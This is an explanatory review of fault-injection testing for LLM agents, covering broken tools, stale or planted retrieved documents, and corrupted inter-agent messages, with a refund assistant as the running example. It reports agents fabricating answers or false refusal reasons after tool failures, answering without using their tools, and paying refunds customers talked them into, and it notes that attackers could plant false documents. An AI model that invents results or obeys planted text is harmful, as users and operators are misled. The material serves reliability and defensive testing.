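| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | A single number arrives instead of a record | 4.0 |
| Explicit error | Returns an error message | "Access denied" | 71.2 |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | The correct record arrives late | 1.5 |
| Silent drop | Never answers | The call hangs | 8.2 |

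A silent drop is not a silent fault, despite its name, because no value arrives. The first two operators come closest to silent faults, though random replacements are often less believable than the outdated policy that misled the refund assistant.

Faults also differ in persistence. A permanent fault, such as an expired password for the lookup tool, recurs on every call until someone repairs it. A transient fault, such as a dropped connection, affects one call and then clears. An intermittent fault comes and goes over a series of calls, as might happen with an overloaded database. Retrying usually works for a transient fault but never for a permanent one, so the persistence an experimenter chooses largely determines which remedies appear to work.

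### From bug reports to a fault model

In September 2025, Iannillo and colleagues collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. They combined each bug report or proposed code change with its comments into a single thread, which gave 103,166 threads. Removing duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages left 57,240. GPT-4o classified each thread by type of failure and persistence. Most, 42,411, described no failure. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand as a check, and agreement was high.

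That left 13,824 threads with a clear type and persistence. Each combination's weight in the fault model is its share of these threads. For instance, 9,075 threads described a permanent explicit error, so the proxy selects that combination with a probability of 65.6 per cent. Permanent faults of all types make up 91.3 per cent of the weight, intermittent faults 8.0 per cent and transient faults 0.75 per cent.

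These weights describe the mix of reported faults, not how often tools fail, because a bug tracker doesn't record successful calls. The mix of faults in operation may also be very different from the reported mix. Suppose the order-lookup tool randomly drops 1,000 of its million calls in a month, and also breaks once after a faulty update. The bug tracker will probably contain one report, about the update, because few people report a dropped call that works on the second try.

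*ChaosLLM*, a 2025 predecessor of MCP-Injector, supports this interpretation. In it, Iannillo writes that most production incidents are transient. Both statements can be true, so Iannillo and colleagues call their fault model a stress profile. The shop could use it to find failure modes missing from its FMEA table, but not to fill in the occurrence column.

All but nine of the 1,905 injected faults were permanent, an even larger share than in the fault model. The proxy selects a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call. An intermittent fault affects at most about one call in ten, and many runs contained only a few calls. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about transient or intermittent faults.

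### What happened in 1,350 runs

The experiment used OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each ran in three agent frameworks: LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK, and a loop from the benchmark MCP-Bench that plans several calls at a time. Each pairing of model and framework ran 25 tasks under three conditions, with three random seeds, for a total of 1,350 runs. The conditions were no proxy, a proxy that changed nothing, and a proxy that injected faults. A judge model scored each finished run out of 10.

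Injecting faults cut the average task score by 60 per cent, from 8.08 with the proxy inactive to 3.23. Depending on the model and framework, between 88 and 97 per cent of faulted runs still finished, meaning only that the agent stopped by itself with an answer. A dashboard that counted finished tasks would therefore have shown a minor problem. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score still fell by 57 per cent.

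That fall largely reflects how well an agent can answer with no tools, because each fault in the profile applies to every tool. In about two thirds of selections, every tool returned a permanent error and the agent had nothing to switch to. Scores fell by 19 per cent on a unit conversion task, which a model can do from memory, and by 97 per cent on a task that needed live data about video games.

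The scoring also treated some sensible behaviour as failure. In one run, the agent scored zero on every measure after it told the user that it couldn't query the map search tool and offered to try another approach. A shop would want its refund assistant to behave this way when the order lookup was down.

Other agents did the opposite and answered without evidence from the tools. Iannillo and colleagues counted 27 such "tool bypass" runs among the 450 with faults. Faults were not the main cause, since 21 runs with the inactive proxy and 16 with no proxy met the same definition. In 17 of the 27, the agent never called a tool, so no fault could reach it. One agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. A low error rate under fault injection can therefore mean the agent never used the component under test.

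LangChain agents finished 96 per cent of faulted runs, compared with 93 per cent for the MCP-Bench loop and 91 per cent for the OpenAI framework. LangChain scores also fell by nearly a point less. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence of a difference between frameworks suggestive, because the statistical results are borderline and the frameworks make different numbers of calls. LangChain also had 14 of the 27 bypass runs, which may account for part of its advantage.

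After a failed call, the MCP-Bench loop tried a different tool 68 per cent of the time, while the other two loops most often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, no agent identified a fault as permanent. Agents assumed they had formatted the request badly and tried again, up to 12 times in a row.

### Error messages and bad data

Explicit errors made up most of the fault model, but other experiments suggest that agents handle them better than silent faults. *ChaosLLM* compared several kinds of fault in 225 runs, using three OpenAI models on five simple tasks. A slow tool did no harm, but a tool that never responded caused most of the timeouts. When the tool's output was obviously garbled, the agents still got 37 of 45 runs right, often by ignoring the tool. When the output was slightly wrong, they got only 20 right, and 24 of the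 other 25 runs ended with a wrong answer and no warning.

ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separates the visibility of a fault from its persistence. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, and each task runs without faults and with four types of fault. The tasks also differ in how many alternative routes are available when a tool fails. An agent recovers if it retries a transient fault, finds another route around a permanent one, or gives up sensibly when no route exists. These are the average recovery rates across nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

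| | Transient (per cent) | Permanent (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81 | 38 |
| Silent fault | 28 | 18 |

Both factors matter, and even warned agents struggle with the permanent explicit errors that make up most of MCP-Injector. The low rates in the second row are more worrying because some of ToolMaze's silent faults are not very subtle, such as a negative number of items in stock.

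*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar gap with a more controlled method. It records every tool response in a normal run, then replays the run with one response changed. Five agent configurations each ran all 120 scenarios. They passed 92 per cent of the scenarios with tool errors, such as timeouts and refused permissions, but only 48 per cent of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five configurations presented it as current.

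Agents may miss such faults because they pay more attention to error messages than to content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an explicit error and 58.8 per cent of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8 per cent of fault-free trials, so the 58.8 per cent figure overstates how often they detected the fault.

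In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the error signal by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that contained no usable answer. When the result was marked as an error, the model never invented an answer or gave a false reason for refusing. When the result was marked "ok" but the value was redacted, it did one or the other 45.3 per cent of the time.

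Models also sometimes ignore tool results they should use, so training them to distrust their tools would not be a simple solution. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models tool results that deliberately contradicted what they had probably memorised, and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the tool. The best model, Grok 4.3, used its tools correctly in 86.33 per cent of cases. An agent that always followed its tools would do well on this benchmark but badly with a corrupted tool. To do well in both cases, an agent would need other evidence about which source to believe.

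### Whether a larger model copes better

Iannillo and colleagues conclude that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" for the two models they tested. Under faults, the 120B model finished 91.1 per cent of its runs and the 20B model 95.6 per cent. That difference could be due to chance, and about half of it existed without faults. Nearly all the unfinished runs hit the time limit, and the larger model tends to write longer outputs. When the 120B model finished, its answers scored slightly higher than the 20B model's, at 3.68 compared with 3.26.

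A fairer measure is the share of its fault-free score that each model keeps. The estimated difference in this share between larger and smaller models was almost zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 0.37. The average score under faults was only 40 per cent of the fault-free average, so that interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm from scale.

The experiment also gave the larger model few chances to show an advantage. Without faults, the two models scored almost the same on finished runs (8.37 and 8.13), so the extra size made little difference on these tasks. Most faults disabled every tool for the whole run, which a better model can't plan around.

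*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including the same pair, with tools that returned plausible wrong results instead of errors. Even within this family, whether size helped depended on the tool. When a second model summarised documents for the agent and got a claim wrong, the 20B model repeated the false claim 54.9 per cent of the time and the 120B model 28.6 per cent. With web search, the larger model was only slightly better, at 77.2 per cent compared with 81.4. With a program that ran calculations, it was slightly worse, at 58.0 per cent compared with 54.6.

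ToolMaze covers more models. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in fault-free success. Recovery from faults also improved, but by only 4.88 points. Zhu and colleagues divide the first gain by the second and conclude that fault tolerance grows 3.66 times more slowly than basic task execution. It is plausible that recovery improves more slowly, but the ratio is uncertain because it compares two different measures and comes from six models by four developers, which differ in training as well as size.

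Results from the same benchmark suggest that warnings about tool failures help stronger models more. Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.75 per cent of tasks with a transient silent fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.75 per cent, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B 6.25 per cent. When the prompt warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover, Qwen rose only to 7.50 per cent, while Claude reached 27.75 per cent and Gemini 43.25 per cent.

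Newer models show a similar pattern. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested agents on counting the catalogue records that met two or three conditions, using a service that ignored or misread part of the request. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of three models on fault-free tasks, but it gave a wrong count in 89.4 per cent of faulted runs, compared with 62.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 59.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the harness warned that a count had failed a consistency check, Sol's rate dropped to 11.3 per cent, while Terra's fell only to 53.9 and Luna's rose to 63.2. The faulty replies looked normal, so Sol's skill at following the task through didn't help until the warning gave it evidence of a fault.

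Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on corrupted search results. All four repeated the false answer about half the time, compared with an average of 68 per cent for the 14 models in the main test. On mathematics tasks, *When Tools Lie* (2026) reports a smaller loss for a stronger model. With corrupted tools, Claude Sonnet's accuracy fell from 100 to 81.5 per cent and Claude Haiku's from 100 to 72.4 per cent. Each model had fewer than 30 corrupted trials, so the gap could be due to chance. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), GPT-4o withstood a single corrupted search result much better than the small Qwen2.5-7B, but also failed when the corruption continued.

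Longer reasoning has mixed effects. Yang and colleagues found that it made two Qwen models less likely to repeat plausible wrong results. Kraishan found that reasoning versions of three models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery.

Stronger models often resist wrong values somewhat better, and some use a warning much better, so the blanket claim that scale doesn't help is too strong. But even recent models accept many silent faults without a warning, so a team that upgrades its model still has to provide that warning.

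### What the harness can catch

Ordinary code in the harness can deal with several of these faults whatever model the agent uses.

| Measure | Fault it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit on each call | A tool that never answers | A payment that succeeds after the harness stops waiting |
| A few retries | A transient error | A permanent error |
| Schema check | Missing fields or the wrong type of data | A wrong value of the right type |
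| Range check | A negative price or a date in the future | A wrong value within the range |
| Consistency check | Results that contradict each other | A fault that affects all the results in the same way |

Retries need a limit and should not apply to every tool. In AgentCheck, retrying raised Llama 3.3 70B's passes on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to all 10. It did the same for refused permissions, because AgentCheck changes only one response and the second attempt therefore always works. A real refusal would usually continue until someone changed the permission. With stale data, the agent passed only 3 or 4 out of 10 scenarios, whichever remedy Mazumder and Lia tried.

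Dip and colleagues tested the crudest version, which sends every call twice and uses the second reply. It worked better than their own method on ToolMaze's one-time silent faults. On faults that persisted, it left 74.4 per cent of answers wrong, compared with 74.0 per cent without protection. It also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. In the refund assistant, the harness could retry the order lookup freely, but retrying a payment risks the double refund listed in the FMEA table.

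Someone has to write the rules for schema and range checks, or a program has to learn them. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, derive theirs from fault-free runs, with rules such as "a price is always positive" or "a returned order number always matches the one requested". When a result breaks a rule, the harness adds a warning and a list of other tools to try. Completion on difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults rose from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent. The gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools, so the agents needed the list as well as the warning. For fault types outside the learned rules, detection fell to 46 per cent.

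A consistency check can sometimes find a wrong value that looks normal. Suppose the shop's catalogue reports 30 red kettles and 70 that are not red, so the total should be 100. If the service ignores the colour filter, it will report 100 red kettles, and the sum will be wrong. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a harness based on checks like this one, after finding that 11 of 15 public research services could silently ignore or cut short part of a request. In one case, the service returned a count 691 times too large.

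The rate of wrong answers depended heavily on what the harness did after a failed check. Among seven open-weight models, 74.0 per cent of answers were wrong with no protection and 70.1 per cent with a warning. The rate fell to 1.7 per cent when the harness withheld the value and accepted only a count that had passed the check. However, agents then usually reported that they couldn't determine the count, and the share of correct answers under faults fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. A shop could accept that trade-off if staff handle uncertain refunds. On six new types of fault, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers only from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, because some of the faults kept the sums consistent.

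Sethi and colleagues suggest a simpler measure for visibly unusable results. They added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write whether retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered. Invented answers and false excuses fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent, and the harness can read the flag with a simple text search. The flag depends on the model recognising the problem, so it gives little protection against a believable wrong value. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

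If the order record gives the kettle's delivery date as 20 days ago when it arrived 40 days ago, the tool's reply still comes on time, with the right fields and a date within any sensible range. Asking again returns the same date. Finding the mistake would take a second source, such as the delivery company's tracking record, and even that wouldn't help if the shop had copied its date from that record.

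## Injecting faults into retrieved documents

A retriever can work exactly as designed and still hand an agent the wrong document. Most retrievers in agent pipelines search by similarity. An embedding model turns each stored passage into a vector (a list of numbers) and does the same with the query. The retriever then scores each passage by the angle between the two vectors:

relevance score = (query · passage) / (length of query vector × length of passage vector)

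A similarity score near 1 means the query and the passage are close in topic and wording. It doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, complete or current. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a store that contains both "the service runs on port 8000" and a later note changing the port to 8080. A question about the port matches both almost equally well.

### Six faults and where to inject them

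Engineers can inject a retrieval fault into the index (the stored collection), the ranking (which orders passages by score and keeps the top few), or the text that the harness gives the model. The table lists six faults applied to the refund assistant. Here, declining means passing the case to a member of staff.

| Fault | Example | Where to inject it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | No passage covers damaged goods | Index: delete the passage | Search again, then decline |
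| Right document ranked too low | The policy comes sixth and the model sees five | Ranking: move it below the cut-off | Search again in other words |
| Outdated version | Last year's policy | Index: put the old file back | Search for the current version, or decline |
| Contradictory documents | Both years' policies | Index: keep both files | Answer if the dates settle it, otherwise decline |
| Truncated passage | The sentence excluding delivery charges is missing | Text: cut off the end | Open the whole document |
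| Wrong entity | The policy of another shop in the same group | Text: swap the passage | Search again |

The model can respond correctly to an outdated version of a document only if something in the passage shows that it is outdated. Otherwise, the harness or the people who maintain the index have to detect the problem.

Research on faults in retrieved documents predates most work on agents. *CLADE* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Barnett and colleagues on retrieval failures, and a 2025 paper in which Joren and colleagues found that models often invent an answer when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer the question.

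The effect of a fault can depend on whether it is injected into a single search result or into the index. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) altered what an agent retrieved at one step of a three-step question and then let it continue. Claude Haiku 4.5 still reached the right answer in 82 to 84 per cent of runs after an empty, irrelevant, false or outdated result. The index was unchanged, so a later search could still return the right document. An old policy file that nobody has deleted stays in the index, so later searches can return it again.

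Some injections also have no effect. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) altered calls inside five running retrieval pipelines, for example by removing the passages that contained the answer or moving them just below the cut-off. Judge models confirmed a fault at the intended stage in only 345 of 634 runs. A campaign should record whether each fault took effect, because a run in which the evidence still reached the model does not prove robustness.

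### One false document in the index

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests multi-step search agents by injecting a fault into the index. Each of its 100 tasks requires the agent to combine several records. In one, the agent must find which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two chains of records lead to the same supplier, but no single document states the answer. The faulted run adds one ordinary-looking document to the index, in this case a short trade review that names a different supplier. Nothing else changes, so the clean run serves as the golden run.

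The agent could search up to 100 times and saw five excerpts each time. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the planted answer on tasks it solved with the clean index.

| Model | Correct, clean index | Correct, false document added | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
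| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.4 should have kept searching, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16 per cent. It still retrieved at least one true record in every faulted run. In two runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent had already received text that refuted the false claim but still gave the false answer.

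A general instruction to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. An instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67, but that instruction largely describes the fault. GPT-5.4 switched on 84 per cent of tasks when the claim appeared to come from a trade review, 83 per cent when it appeared to come from an official audit report, and even on 54 per cent when it appeared to come from an anonymous forum post.

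Much of the drop was due to the design, because the model could find the false answer in one document but needed several to find the true one. When the researchers replaced one chain with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4 scored 63, and the share of tasks that switched fell to 36 per cent. That version is closer to the refund assistant, where both policies state their rules plainly. The model scored 91 when it was given all the records and the false document at once. These follow-up tests used one model and one run each, and the scoring gives no credit for declining to answer. GPT-5.4 also retrieved the false document in every faulted run of the main setup, so the results don't show how often a model would retrieve a stray file from a real collection.

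An attacker could plant such a document, but a careless summary can do the same damage by accident. *SoK* (2026) cites a 90 per cent success rate for attacks with as few as five crafted documents.

### Missing and incomplete passages

An agent that never finds the key document rarely answers correctly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions where some found the key evidence and others didn't. Those that found it were right 73.8 per cent of the time. Those that didn't were right 2.2 per cent of the time, so they would nearly always have done better to decline than to answer.

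Even small models can abstain when the evidence is missing. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. They answered at most 3 per cent of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6 per cent when one passage contained a wrong name in place of the right one. The instruction did not prevent this because the false passage contained enough information to give an answer.

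*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested search agents by replacing their search tool with a model that wrote documents to order. Across 12 systems and 33,600 runs, agents rejected irrelevant documents more easily than relevant but false ones. The research agent DR-Tulu gave wrong answers in 33.8 per cent of runs when every document was irrelevant and 59.1 per cent when every document was false.

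Missing information is more dangerous when the collection still contains an outdated document that suggests a wrong answer. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E et al., 2026) had seven models build customer support agents from a company's documents, then tested the agents on the same 67 tickets with different versions of those documents. Deleting decisive clauses from two rules lowered the pass rate by a median of 15 percentage points. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, the agents built by six of the seven models failed every ticket that depended on it and sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note.

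Adding contradictory drafts did not reduce accuracy, because the collection was small enough for the builders to read in full and discard the old pages. Those pages carried dates or labels such as "draft", but Devanathan and colleagues warn that contradictions in real collections are often unmarked.

There is less evidence on truncated passages. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) examines 30 cases in which an agent found the right document but the excerpt left out every passage it needed. Agents that continued with the faulty excerpt completed 19 tasks. When the researchers swapped in one of the missing passages, the agents completed 24 and averaged about 4 further searches instead of 11. The agents were apparently right to search again, but the extra searches often failed to make up for the missing text. All of the improvement came from one of the two groups of tasks, so it might not generalize.

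### Old and new versions together

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested similarity search with questions about the current value of 468 facts that had changed, such as the team a cyclist rides for. The retriever ranked an outdated statement first for 53 per cent of the questions, roughly what choosing at random between the versions would give.

Sorting the top two results by date put the current statement first 92.5 per cent of the time. But the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, which read the top five results, fell from 55.8 to 32.9 per cent. The old statements were still in its input, and nothing marked them as old. GLM-4.6 improved only from 61.1 to 67.7 per cent. A team that measured only the ranking would have thought the sorting had almost solved the problem. When Murshed showed the year beside each statement, both models reached about 95 per cent.

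Comparing dates is a simple way to handle outdated documents, but the newest document is not always the one in force. A draft of next year's policy is newer than the current one, and an order delivered before a change may still fall under the old rule. If the current version is missing, there is nothing to compare the old one with. *HoH* (2025) reports that having only outdated passages is worse than having no relevant passage.

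### From an old policy to a $53 refund

The engineers test the refund assistant for this fault by putting last year's policy back into a copy of the index and repeating the request about the broken kettle. The old and current passages differ only in a phrase about the delivery charge, so their relevance scores are close. Suppose the old one scores 0.87 and the current one 0.86. The harness passes on only the top result. As in the earlier example, the planning model then proposes a $53 refund, the checking model approves it against the same old passage, and the refund tool pays it.

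Every component after the retriever correctly processed the text it received, which is why the outdated policy row had such a poor detection score in the FMEA table.

Giving the checking model its own search would not help, since it would query the same index and get the same old page. A fault injection test could hide this if the engineers altered only the text that the planning model received. The checking model's search would then return the current policy, and the model could reject the $53. The team would wrongly conclude that the second search protects against an old file.

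The harness rule against refunds above the item price would stop this payment, but only because last year's policy was more generous. If last year's policy had instead allowed only 14 days for a claim, the planning model would reject the claim because the kettle arrived 20 days ago, and the harness would have no payment to check. The campaign should therefore include old policies that are stricter than the current one.

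A more general safeguard is to store the dates between which each policy applies and have the harness drop any passage outside those dates before either model sees it. This still relies on someone entering an end date, and that may well be the person who forgot to delete the file. Another option is to rewrite the collection whenever a rule changes. Devanathan and colleagues tested this in a simulated airline with more than 10,000 documents. Agents that searched the raw documents had pass rates 11 to 13 percentage points lower on tickets about changed rules than on tickets about new ones. For agents that used material rewritten at each update, the gap was 3 to 7 points.

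### A component with no error signal

A broken tool often returns an error message, whereas a similarity search normally returns the nearest passages, however poor they are. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) notes that retrieval therefore gives no signal about whether to answer, search again or decline. It cites an earlier result in which wrong answers rose from 10.2 per cent with no documents to 66.1 per cent with insufficient ones. A minimum relevance score would filter out passages on other subjects, but not an outdated version of the right policy.

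Other kinds of search can at least make missing evidence easier to notice. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a test that removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. An agent using conventional hybrid search invented answers to 12.8 per cent of the questions, compared with 8.3 per cent for one that searched with explicit conditions on the wording. The researchers think repeated failed searches made it clearer that the evidence was absent.

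The final answer is also unreliable as a signal, because a model may know it from training. Naveed and colleagues found at least one faulty stage in 551 of 1,500 ordinary runs, and 202 of these faulty runs still gave a correct answer. Rousseau and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini at medium effort answered 60 per cent of questions from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia, when every document was false. On a newer and more obscure set, scores fell almost to zero. A campaign that uses well-known facts can therefore make an agent look robust when it has ignored its documents. Rousseau and colleagues recommend first asking each question without documents to find out what the model already knows.

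A model can also override a correct document because of what it learned in training. For example, the planning model might refund the delivery charge because many shops do, even when its context includes the current policy. Setiawan cites a 2021 study in which models tended to answer from memory rather than from an altered passage, and a 2024 study in which they readily accepted a false passage if it was coherent. The outcome is therefore hard to predict.

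A customer can have a similar effect. Devanathan and colleagues tested agents with simulated customers who politely asked for refunds or exceptions they were not entitled to. About nine in ten of the agents paid, often with the correct rule available. Retrieval faults cannot expose this failure, because the document is correct. The shop would have to look for it in fault-free runs by comparing each payment with the policy.

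## Injecting faults into messages between agents

When several agents divide a task, many of them never see the original policy document or tool reply and instead read what another agent wrote about it. A wrong statement by one agent then becomes a faulty input for the next. Engineers can test how far such errors spread by deliberately altering the messages between agents.

### Fifteen faults and three ways to inject them

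*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 faults for multi-agent systems, eight within a single agent and seven between agents. It injects these faults in three ways, none of which changes the system's code.

| Origin | Category | Faults | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within an agent | Planning | Unworkable plan; missing key information | Rewrite the agent's output |
| Within an agent | Memory | Lost history; over-compressed context | Rewrite the agent's output |
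| Within an agent | Reasoning | Hallucination | Rewrite the agent's output |
| Within an agent | Action | Wrong tool; wrong parameter value; wrong parameter format | Rewrite the agent's output |
| Between agents | Configuration | Ambiguous role; blind trust in another agent | Change an agent's standing instructions |
| Between agents | Instruction | Contradictory request; vague request | Change the user's request |
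| Between agents | Communication | Message returned to its sender; message repeated many times; message sent to unrelated agents | Reroute or copy the message |

To inject a hallucination, for example, the software intercepts an agent's output and has GPT-5-mini replace a correct fact with a plausible false one, or change "likely" to "certainly". It uses only ordinary code to delete old messages or break the format of a tool call.

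The two origins are less distinct than they appear in the table. A planning fault enters as rewritten output, so the receiving agent just gets a bad message. A contradictory request comes from the user and would confuse a single agent too.

### Three systems under fault

Jia and colleagues tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes programs by passing work down a fixed line of roles, which share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judging agent can send an answer back for correction. Camel pairs two agents that shop on a simulated website. For each fault, they calculated a robustness score:

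robustness score = tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it

These are the scores for the first two systems, in per cent. Ranges cover results from both models and, in the third and fifth rows, from several faults.

| Injected fault | MetaGPT (fixed line) | Table-Critic (review loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 44–56 | Over 89 |
| Ambiguous role | 24–32 | 79–91 |
| Contradictory or vague request | At most 14 | 17–41 |
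| Blind trust | 0 | 6–71 |
| Repeated, returned or misdirected messages | Over 93 | Not tested |

Jia and colleagues conclude that review loops neutralise more than 40 per cent of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. That figure seems to come from the first row, where the gap with DeepSeek-V3 is about 45 percentage points. The gap is weaker evidence about architecture than it looks, because each system did a different kind of task. One wrong line usually makes a program fail its tests, but a system may still answer a question about a table correctly when its plan is clumsy.

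They also ran each task only once per condition. With no faults injected, Camel solved only 33 to 38 per cent of its tasks, so it would probably fail some of those on a second run even without a fault. The score counts such failures as damage from the fault.

A shared message pool helped in some cases. When the injector removed key information, MetaGPT still scored above 90 per cent because later roles could find the missing details in the pool. Camel, which has no such pool, scored about 67 per cent. When the injector added hallucinations, MetaGPT scored 45 per cent with GPT-5 and 23 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, apparently because the stronger model was better at comparing a message with the original task.

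To test blind trust, the engineers told Table-Critic's judging agent to accept everything from the answering agent, then put errors into the answering agent's reasoning. The score was 6.32 per cent with GPT-5, the stronger model, and 70.61 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 followed the instruction and rarely started the correction loop, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the reasoning. Developers couldn't rely on this behaviour for protection, since a model that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one. The result shows that a review loop stops being a safeguard when someone corrupts the reviewer's instructions.

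### How the agents recovered

Jia and colleagues sort the recoveries they observed by what made them possible:

- **Mechanism:** the system's structure allows another attempt, through a retry or a review loop.
- **Rule:** ordinary code removes the problem, for example by discarding duplicate messages.
- **Prompt:** an agent's instructions keep it in its role despite the disturbance.
- **Reasoning:** a model notices a contradiction or works out what a garbled message must have meant.

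Rules were the most dependable where they applied. MetaGPT's filters caught every repeated or misdirected message before it could disrupt an agent. Mechanisms corrected every tool-call error they responded to, but tasks could still fail after the immediate error was repaired, and the final success rate was sometimes as low as about 61 per cent.

The figures for the other two kinds of recovery are harder to interpret. Prompt-level recovery counts as activated in 100 per cent of blind trust runs, including those in which the judge accepted everything, so this figure can't be a detection rate. The individual cases are more useful. In some, the agent noticed that a request contradicted itself but had no way to ask the user about it, which a developer can fix by adding a tool for asking questions.

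### Altering the model's replies

AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, injects faults one level lower, into the replies that each agent receives from its model provider. Its *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists six types of fault: server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30 per cent of their length, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each can affect text or a tool call, and can occur once, on every model call, on 30 per cent of calls at random, or on the first three. These options give 48 configurations, and eight compound faults and nine that vary the position bring the total to 65.

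The table gives the average loss in pass rate, in percentage points, on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

| System | Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Evolutionary | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

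In these results, the robustness ranking changes with the model, although AgentChaos describes it as identical under all four. Only MapCoder keeps the same rank, which is last. EvoMAC is the most robust system with Claude and the second worst with each of the other three models. The evidence that a pipeline is fragile is still strong, because MapCoder loses at least twice as much as any other system with every model, and all four designs did the same tasks, unlike in MAS-FIRE.

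Part of the difference could come from how many model calls each system makes. If each call has a 30 per cent chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 51 per cent for a system that makes two calls and 97 per cent for one that makes ten. The averages therefore reflect both how often faults occur in a design and how well it tolerates them.

The worst losses were 62.39 points when every call was faulty and 86.36 points for a compound fault in MapCoder. Faults on every call also removed most of the difference between designs. Truncated replies did more harm than server errors, which agents usually noticed and retried. Automatic methods identified the type of fault less than 56 per cent of the time overall, and truncation only 4.3 per cent of the time.

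### Lost, late and incomplete messages

Zhou and colleagues sort problems with message delivery between agents into 29 categories: 20 network causes, such as packet loss or a broken connection; seven faults that the receiving agent can observe; and two groups of consequences for the system. The seven observable faults are messages that are late, missing, changed in meaning, incomplete, repeated, out of order or stale, and malformed.

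The experiment covered 100 tasks, three models and three arrangements of agents. In the sequential arrangement, a worker sends evidence through a verifier to a deciding agent. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegates to the worker and judges the evidence. The "flat" arrangement keeps the sequential path, but the worker also sends a copy of the evidence directly to the deciding agent.

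Of 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2 per cent ended in failure. The scoring was strict, and some of those tasks also failed without a fault. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence. The final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete.

Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7 per cent gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2 per cent for incomplete messages, which can look finished, and 26.3 per cent for corrupted ones. It was zero for late messages and for missing ones, which stop the work.

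The flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0 per cent of faulted runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for the sequential arrangement and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchical one. This advantage depends on where the faults were injected. Five of the six fault conditions in the main experiment affected the handover of evidence, and the flat arrangement's second copy was sent before the injector could affect it. When the fault struck an earlier request or tool result, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point. A second route helps if it separates from the first before the fault occurs.

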